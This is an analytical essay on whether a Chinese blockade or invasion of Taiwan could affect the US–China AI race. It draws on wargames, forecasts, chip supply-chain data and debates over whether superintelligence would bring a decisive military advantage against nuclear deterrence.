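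The designers ran their base case three times, using the assumptions they thought most likely. In two runs, the Chinese troops ashore failed to take a major city and ran out of supplies within 10 days, according to Vermilion China's *#26*, a commentary on the games. In the other, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it for most of the time, and their position was indefensible by the 21st day. The commentary also criticizes the assumption that American forces in the Pacific could draw on the whole US stock of munitions, because moving the munitions to the right places in time would be very hard. The results also depend on the United States joining the fight, and Chinese leaders may doubt that it would.

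The blockade game is set in 2028. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, uses "blockade" for any Chinese effort to stop ships on their way to Taiwan, so the mildest version is what other analysts call a quarantine. The game has an escalation ladder for each side:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize ships without opening fire | Taiwan's forces stay close to their own coast |
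| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that board or attack ships |
| 3 | Chinese forces openly attack merchant ships and their escorts | American forces join the fight inside the blockade zone |
| 4 | China strikes Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | American forces strike outside the zone, including mainland China |

In 21 of the 26 runs, the organizers fixed each side's escalation level to see what happened at those levels. In the other five, the teams could escalate or de-escalate as they chose. In every run, the organizers assumed that China had decided on a blockade, that Taiwan resisted, and that nobody used nuclear weapons.

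Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard and militia alone. It struggled once the Chinese military joined in, even with American munitions. When American forces stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island. Energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario, while coal would last 7 weeks and oil 20 weeks without new deliveries.

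When American forces intervened, convoys usually kept the island supplied, but often with heavy losses. In one run with both sides at level 3, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level before recovering. Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

Two of the five free-play games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. The players were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each apparent escalation with a small one of their own. In other games, they found a way to stop. Five games are too few to estimate how often a blockade would lead to general war. Even if they were a random sample of real crises, which they aren't, two out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. But the games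 do show how a blockade could lead to strikes on the Chinese mainland, where China's data centers are, without anyone planning to attack AI.

Cancian concludes that a blockade is not an easy or safe option for China. It would also be a poor first step toward an invasion because it alerts other countries. The report advises Washington not to treat a blockade like an invasion. American forces could wait a week or two before fighting, while diplomats assembled a coalition and prepared offers that would let Beijing declare victory and lift the blockade.

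### Current forecasts

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different events. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a market titled "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?" Any offensive meant to take control of "any portion" of Taiwan's territory counts, including its inhabited outlying islands. An attempt to seize Kinmen, a few miles off China's coast, would therefore count even if China didn't attack the main island. The price was 13% on July 29, 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks such markets.

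Metaculus, a platform where forecasters compete for accuracy, has a narrower question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In November 2025 its forecasters gave a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in about April 2026, though it will settle according to the Metaculus question. If both numbers are right, the risk in 2028 and 2029 together is about 28%, almost three times the risk over the preceding two years. Nothing in the evidence suggests such a jump. The figures in the "Taiwan war timelines" post, 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, also come from Manifold, and the post's author thought the 22% was perhaps a bit high.

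Forecasts for a blockade are higher than those for an invasion, but less reliable. In 2025, Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) showed a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Only 90 people had forecast on it, compared with 886 on the invasion question, and the figures predate the latest purges and the March 2026 intelligence assessment. A coast guard quarantine also might not count as "full-scale".

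In the Atlantic Council's latest Global Foresight survey, 70% of nearly 450 security experts believed that China would try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, six years beyond the period considered here, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. The share was 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. These figures are the share of experts who expect an attack, not the probability of one. If every expert thought an attack was 55% likely, all of them might say they expected one. The rising share suggests that security experts have become more pessimistic, even as the American intelligence agencies have played down 2027 as a likely date.

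### From an annual risk to a chance by 2030

Converting these forecasts to annual probabilities makes them easier to compare. If the chance of an event is *p* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Metaculus figure of 10% covered a little over two years, so it works out to about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of a full-scale invasion in the three years left before 2030 is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The purges and the intelligence assessment are reasons to estimate somewhat lower.

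The same method converts Polymarket's 13% over 17 months to about 9% a year, or 25% before 2030. That estimate also covers attacks on small islands, so it doesn't contradict the lower one.

The "Taiwan war timelines" argument also depends on when AGI arrives. At an invasion risk of 5% a year, the chance that an invasion comes before AGI is about 10% if AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and about 34% if it arrives at the end of 2034. Adding blockades would raise both figures.

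The risk will vary from year to year. China's party congress in late 2027, the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States, and AI could each change it. If Chinese leaders came to believe, as they do in *AI 2027*, that an American lead was about to become permanent, the risk would rise in the last year or two before AGI. The flat 5% estimate doesn't include that increase.

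## What losing Taiwan's chip factories would do to the AI race

Chinese leaders who feared an American lead in AI would gain from cutting off Taiwan only if it hurt American AI companies soon enough and more than it hurt Chinese ones. That depends on how much of the work of making a chip happens in Taiwan and how long American companies could manage with the chips they already have.

### The steps that depend on Taiwan

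A chip factory, or fab, prints a chip's design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies, which do the calculating, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most of this memory comes from South Korea.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips vary widely. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle from February 2026, puts it at 90%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62%, and the research firm IBISWorld estimates 63%, with South Korea making up the other 37%. The lower figures measure production capacity, including South Korean lines that the leading AI chips don't use, so the 90% figure is a better guide for AI.

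Packaging would be harder to replace than logic. TSMC does 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, according to the news site Domino Theory, and in June 2026 there was a gap of about 20% between supply and demand for its main process, CoWoS. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. In an emergency, AI companies could outbid phone makers for logic dies made outside Taiwan, but they couldn't get much more packaging this way because they already use nearly all of it.

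### How far other plants could fill the gap

The largest effort to move this work abroad is TSMC's $265 billion complex in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company plans six fabs and two packaging plants, with more to follow. The first fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That generation is good enough for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC expects the second fab to make 3-nanometer chips in volume from the second half of 2027, two years after workers finished the building. It expects the third to make 2-nanometer chips by the end of the decade. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the third fab would start receiving equipment in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date.

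Dies made in America won't help much in a blockade if they still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. Nvidia's first American-made AI chip, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, celebrated in Phoenix in October 2025, still had to go to a factory in Taiwan to be finished. TSMC began early construction of an Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Domino Theory expects it to be complete in 2028 and to need at least another year to reach good yields. TSMC's 10-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported in June, might provide some capacity sooner.

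Even the finished complex would replace only part of Taiwan's output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Mickle reports that the United States would still make only 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.

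TSMC also plans to make more advanced chips in Japan than it first intended, according to Semafor. South Korea's Samsung is the closest to a ready substitute for TSMC, but getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, as Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. A new fab takes two to three years to build. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much bleaker prediction that microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A full war could also interrupt exports from South Korea and Japan, including the memory that every AI chip needs.

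### Why undamaged factories would probably stop

China could stop the fabs without bombing them, because they need a steady supply of electricity and Taiwan imports most of its fuel. In the CSIS blockade games, natural gas ran out in about 10 days. Taiwan could give the fabs priority for the remaining power, but only by taking it from homes and other industries. Bloomberg Economics adds that cyberattacks could cut off utilities, and that engineers might not want to go to work during a siege.

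The fabs also need a constant flow of foreign supplies. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from the Dutch company ASML, and many of the specialty chemicals come from Japan. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Chinese companies supply almost all the gallium and germanium that chipmakers use. Early in 2026, the war in Iran stopped production in Qatar, which normally supplies 34% of the world's helium, and chipmakers in East Asia soon faced a shortage. A blockade would interrupt all these supplies at once and keep finished chips from leaving.

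A fab idled by a lack of supplies could need months to resume exports after a blockade ended. Bloomberg Economics expects global chip inventories to run out within weeks. But according to a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Mickle obtained, many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months.

### How quickly a cutoff would hurt

AI companies would keep the chips already in their data centers, so a cutoff would reduce only the supply of new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 units of compute, that this would double to 140 in a year without a war, and that 80% of the new chips come from Taiwan. If Taiwan is cut off on the first day, the country adds only the 14 units from elsewhere and reaches 84, 40% less than without a war.

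The table extends the example. This assumes chips arrive evenly through each year, planned compute doubles again in the second year, and other plants still supply a fifth of the planned additions.

| Time since the cutoff | Without a cutoff | Taiwan cut off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 87.5 | 73.5 | 16% |
| 6 months | 105 | 77 | 27% |
| 1 year | 140 | 84 | 40% |
| 2 years | 280 | 112 | 60% |

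American compute keeps growing in this example, but much more slowly than planned. Even if every new chip came from Taiwan, total compute would be 50% below plan after a year. Chips in warehouses would delay the effect further, while breakdowns among installed chips would speed it up a little.

The leading AI project might not be affected by the shortage. In *AI 2027*, the President can use the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 of America's 70 units. With that larger share, OpenBrain would have 60 units after a year without Taiwan, compared with 40 after a year of normal growth with its original share. The President could take over those data centers without a blockade, but a blockade would make the decision easier to justify.

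A blockade would probably work poorly as a last-minute way to stop superintelligence. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. If a blockade began at the start of that period, the United States would have about a third less compute than planned by the end, and the average shortfall over the nine months would be smaller. Research would probably slow by less than the shortfall in compute, because some progress comes from better methods, though testing those methods also takes compute.

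A blockade would have to begin about a year and a half before a given date to cut American compute on that date to less than half of what it would have been. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, so the blockade would have to begin around the middle of 2027. Chinese leaders would have to accept the risk of war before they had much proof that AI was about to become decisive. By the time they had that proof, a blockade would be too slow. A blockade could matter more if the two countries were nearly level in AI, or if the final advance took several years, as it does at the slow end of *AI 2027*'s range.

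### Which country would lose more ground

A war would almost certainly slow AI development overall. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* acknowledges that it is less clear who would gain an advantage, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. The US would presumably stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. China's own fabs would be hard to shut down without bombing them, but they can't yet make enough chips, and the chips they do make lag behind the best. A lack of compute forced DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, to delay a model in 2025, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

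If China started the illustrative year with 10 units, its share in *AI 2027*, and doubled that without Taiwan's help, the American advantage would shrink from 7:1 to about 4:1. China would still be far behind, even though this assumption is generous to it. After a second year on the same terms, the ratio would be just under 3:1.

China probably wouldn't gain much by capturing the fabs. Either side might destroy them in the fighting, and much of TSMC's advantage lies in the knowledge of engineers who might refuse to work for China. China could gain more by bargaining. It might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. American officials who didn't expect AGI soon might consider that a small concession. If they agreed, Chinese AI progress would speed up.

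American financial markets and investment rely heavily on optimism about AI, so a market crash caused by war could stop companies from building data centers even where they could still get chips. But a government at war might make AI a military priority and pay for it directly.

### The cost to the world economy

The shortage would affect much more than AI. Bloomberg Economics modeled how much GDP would be lost in the first year of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and in the first year of a blockade without such a war.

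| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, more than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%. These estimates combine missing chips, lost trade and falling markets. They assume the disruption lasts a year, which is probably too long for a blockade. But the war case also assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. If every industry that needs chips had to stop, a war would cost more than 15% of global GDP.

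The 2022 industry report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 11% of its output and China 16%. The two studies differ on the size of the damage, but China loses more in both. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses almost three times as large a share of its economy as the United States does. A blockade meant to slow American AI would therefore be very expensive for China, and its leaders would have to consider AI important enough to justify the cost.

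### Whether dependence on Taiwan prevents an attack

The belief that these losses protect Taiwan is called the "silicon shield". The journalist Craig Addison introduced the term in 2000, according to Asia Times. He argued that America would defend Taiwan's technology exports as it had defended Kuwait's oil in 1991. In a later version of the argument, China won't attack because its own economy needs the chips. Only this later version depends on China's continued access to the chips.

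TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers strengthens the argument. An article in War on the Rocks says that if TSMC could run entirely on Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to invade to seize it. Because the fabs need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, China would capture factories it couldn't operate. The article calls this interdependence a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. It is a good reason not to invade to acquire the fabs, but it doesn't deter anyone who only wants to stop America from using them.

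Powers-Riggs, of CSIS, and Bresnick, of Georgetown University, worry that America's reliance on Taiwan would become a reason for China to attack if China believed it was falling irrevocably behind in AI and had less to lose from stopping the fabs. American export controls have already reduced what China gets from TSMC. The opportunity is temporary, they add, because China would gain less from cutting off Taiwan once plants elsewhere could meet American demand. They didn't expect America to become much less dependent on Taiwan before 2030. The Arizona fabs could therefore make an attack less attractive in the 2030s while giving China a reason to act before they are ready.

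Thompson accepts both arguments. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, Thompson thinks China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board", which it could do with missiles, without invading. To avoid this, Thompson wants to make China depend on TSMC by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and TSMC's services. But this would give China more compute, which the export controls are meant to prevent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, the analyst Claus Aasholm suggests China might want to do this because a war that knocked out the chip industries of Taiwan and South Korea would leave China as the world's largest chipmaker.

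Other analysts doubt that chips would decide whether China goes to war over Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls Taiwan's "silicon shield" a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous economic damage if it thought its chance of unification was slipping away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* also concludes that China's dependence on the chips doesn't make war less likely. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, made a similar point to chip executives in February 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine despite the damage to its own economy. Eyck Freymann, interviewed in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* (2026), calls the shield real but overrated.

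The strongest of these arguments is that politics would drive China's decision on Taiwan. China claimed the island long before it made chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept this argument, and they call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. Chips would matter most if the political decision was already close. The expected economic losses would then give China a reason to wait, while a belief that America was about to win the AI race would give it a reason to act, even if a blockade came too late to change the result.

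## Whether superintelligence would bring a quick military victory

A government would risk war to stop a rival's AI project only if it thought losing the race would be worse. That fear depends on the military claim that a lead of months or a few years in AI would become a decisive strategic advantage. If the claim is wrong, most of the reason for the strikes planned in *AI 2027* and for cutting off Taiwan's chips disappears, though leaders might still act on it.

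### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series. He argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. If they compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, the first country to have them would soon face opponents with hopelessly outdated weapons.

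Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched its numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

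A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so a lead of two or three years would roughly reproduce the Gulf War gap. A three-month lead would produce a gap of only two and a half years, which is not unusual between large armies. Aschenbrenner does say that "mere months" could be decisive, but his argument doesn't depend on this rate of progress. He suggests that even before they were widely deployed, the first superintelligences might win through hacking, new bioweapons, or limited drone swarms that threatened every enemy leader with instant death.

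The Gulf War is an awkward model for a war between the United States and China. The coalition fought with weapons it had spent decades developing, after months of moving troops into place and more than five weeks of bombing. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The United States also had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars.

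Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome a nuclear arsenal too. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage an adversary's nuclear forces from inside its territory, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

### Why nuclear weapons raise the bar

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, in an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that, until nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now a state losing badly on the battlefield can still ruin the winner. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't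 safely invade it. Fearon argues that an AI boom that made America many times richer wouldn't change that.

Fearon compares major wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which favor the stronger side, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. To bring a quick victory over a nuclear power, AI would therefore have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense.

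Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike." This is difficult even for a very reliable attacker. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, the attacker must destroy each one separately, and each attempt has a 99% chance of success. On average three warheads survive, and the chance that none do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to succeed about 99.965% of the time. With the original 99% success rate, a missile defense that stopped 90% of the surviving warheads would raise the chance that nothing got through to 74%, which still leaves about one chance in four of losing at least one city.

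In practice, an attacker's failures to destroy warheads wouldn't be independent. Missing a single submarine may spare as many as 200 warheads, and one successful trick could protect every launcher that used it. The attacker also has to strike before the rival can launch on warning, which means the rival fires its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack.

### Hacking

Hacking is the quickest route to victory, because an AI could develop the attack entirely inside a data center, and the best models of 2026 are already very good at hacking. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that "some superhuman hacking scheme" might deactivate an enemy's forces.

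*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate testimony based on a RAND paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, discusses a similar possibility. The first problem is a sudden "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own, though it would still have its missiles. The other four are a broader shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during the race. Fearon thinks the first two are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and worries more about amateurs.

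Nuclear command networks are a particularly hard target, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American network alone consists of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers around the world are 700 meters underground. Hackers would probably need lasting access, which the defender might discover and mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. The same risk would keep them from testing their malware on the real network, and a simulation would be only as good as their knowledge of secret equipment. Fearon adds that states could disconnect more of their equipment from outside networks. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or a coup.

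Even cutting off a country's nuclear forces from its leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the crew to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks hacking might mostly buy time for the rest of an attack.

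### Drones, robots and new weapons

An army of drones or robots needs factories. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares the task to Willow Run, where Ford was making a bomber every hour three years after the government's first request. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could do a similar conversion in one year, which Alexander doubts. Aschenbrenner thinks robots could add "a few years of delay." Either way, a country with a head start of a few months might have its robot army only a few months before its rival, which could watch the factories being built.

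Drones could still win a regional war quickly, even if no country lost its nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that AI-guided targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AI would favor defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves.

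Reaching a nuclear arsenal would be harder for drones. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of drones the size of mice. They would have to get into guarded bases deep inside the target country and disable submarines at sea, without anyone catching one too early. A drone that small couldn't store enough energy for a long journey, so agents or larger machines would have to bring it close.

Bioweapons would probably work too slowly to prevent retaliation, since soldiers who are falling ill can still launch missiles. Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of a pathogen aimed at particular ethnic groups. Fearon thinks human genetic variation would make such a weapon hard to design, though he considers it a real risk.

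Nobody can estimate how long it would take to build a weapon that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner's example is some way of remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. Fearon likens this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, racing for it wouldn't make much sense, because people couldn't trust even their own leaders with that much power. Fearon's objection is a good reason not to base policy on imaginary weapons, but it doesn't prove that no such weapon is possible. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but couldn't convince his colleagues, and the first atomic bombs exploded 12 years later.

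### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are usually the safest part of a nuclear force. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could search for them by combining faint sonar, magnetic and satellite signals that human analysts would miss.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that this could work. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers would search down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028, and a complete system would take longer.

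The defender can respond in the meantime. Navies could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces can protect them. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could even move submarines to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

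AI may do better against the missile trucks that Russia and China use. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train on. AI could narrow down where a launcher might be, and the attacker could then bombard that area with nuclear warheads. But Russia and China could cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, all without advanced AI. Crews could also choose their routes by tossing a coin, and even a genius can't guess coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes the same point about war in general, that an unpredictable enemy limits what superior intelligence can gain.

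Better analysis of existing data is probably the most likely source of a surprise breakthrough, because it needs no new hardware. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other countries might not know such a breakthrough had happened, but would notice an ocean full of new sensors. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

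### Missile defense

An interceptor has to tell a warhead apart from cheap decoys and hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If those missiles had been nuclear, the same success rate would have let three through. Israel is also small and much easier to defend than the United States. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

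Cost has been the main obstacle to missile defense. In Pimpale's example, an attacker can build another missile for $1 million, but the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the leading country. That country might then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid full price for new missiles.

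The numbers don't quite support that conclusion. A tenfold cut would reduce the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching the $100,000 interceptor in Pimpale's example would take a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies to show that research, development and administration, which AI might automate, make up roughly half to 70% of their spending. If AI made all of that work free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require large savings on manufacturing and parts, and Pimpale expects some of these. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

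A perfect missile shield also wouldn't stop nuclear weapons that arrive by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, and hide them there in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

### Replies to Fearon

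Fearon's argument is weaker if the defender doesn't have time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a rival's launchers might be exposed for a short time before its government noticed. Lalwani said a takeoff that fast "could really change the calculus." Even then, the attacker would have to trust an untested system, work its findings into war plans and rehearse thousands of steps.

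Another reply is that a first strike doesn't have to be perfect. American policy has long aimed to limit damage by threatening the enemy's nuclear forces, on the theory that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI that could help destroy 90% of China's arsenal might make American threats more credible, even if no president ordered the attack. Most academic specialists doubt that this matters much, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Pimpale adds that very accurate, low-yield warheads could cut a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

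AI might also bring down a government without a battle. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's rulers fall to protests and a coup, and nuclear weapons are of little use against either. Fearon calls it "fanciful" that AI could quickly get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division instead. But a coup may need only a divided country and a few officers who change sides, so this objection is harder for him to answer than the ones about missiles and submarines.

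On this evidence, a lead of a few months probably wouldn't let the United States safely disarm China or Russia. Malware is the weapon the leading country could most easily build in that time, and it probably can't destroy a second-strike force. The satellites, interceptors and robots that might threaten such a force would take years to build, and the rival could notice many of them in advance. A lead of several years would be more dangerous, especially if the rival had fallen too far behind to keep improving its defenses.

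### How fast armed forces have adopted AI

Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that a country's ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to invent it. Fearon argues that even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, adopting it would require people to set up factories and production, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Many of those decisions would set one part of an organization against another, and a smarter computer can't simply resolve those conflicts.

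In 2017 the US military began Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone video. It adopted newer general-purpose models more gradually. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform with AI tools for its employees, according to Foreign Affairs. By then ChatGPT had been public for three years. Giving employees AI tools is a much smaller change than redesigning how an army fights.

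Three years is only a rough guide to future delays. Once a military has a working platform, it can replace one AI model with a better one fairly quickly, so the delay for data analysis and hacking could shrink to months or even weeks, though it can't replace its submarines and missiles that way. Governments in a crisis may also accept risks they would reject in peacetime.

Some military powers may already be adopting AI faster than is safe. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, describes three competing powers adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure "at speed," without having agreed on what meaningful human control would require. The Foreign Affairs article warns that AI systems can invent facts and that opponents can fool them, and urges the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear early warning. Adopting AI in this way could make an accidental war more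 likely without making a quick victory more likely.

### What leaders believe

A belief in quick victory could cause a strike even if it is false. In another essay in the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. He thinks that if Chinese leaders expected a decisive defeat in the race, they might feel the kind of desperation that led Japan to start a disastrous war in 1941.

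Leaders could order a strike without being certain that a rival's lead would become decisive. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance that it will, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *H* the expected harm from striking. A strike looks worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *H*. If losing the race seems 20 times as bad as the expected harm from a strike, and the strike has an even chance of working, then any chance above 10% that the lead will be decisive is enough. The expected harm from secret sabotage is usually lower than from a missile attack, so leaders could order it with even less confidence.

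Winter-Levy described a reason for caution. Leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what it would be like to live in a world where a rival had won the AI race, so the danger of nuclear war may weigh more heavily with them.

Fearon also thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Attempts to protect nuclear forces could make such a crisis more dangerous. If leaders let lower-ranking commanders launch missiles, for instance, an enemy couldn't stop retaliation by cutting communications, but an unauthorized launch would become more likely. Pimpale expects such changes to begin before anyone has finished the weapons that prompted them. The threatened country might also attack its rival's AI and chip industries. It would have to do so early, before the rival's AIs were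 smart enough to develop the weapons.

Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also distinguishes technological progress from beliefs about it, and relates both to the risks countries will take in adding AI to nuclear systems.

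Strong claims about AGI are already appearing in military publications. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 article from Marine Corps University's press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the race and survive it. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war if its rival feels insecure. But he concedes that AI companies influence beliefs about AGI more than the US government does, and the companies have strong reasons to promise investors dramatic results.

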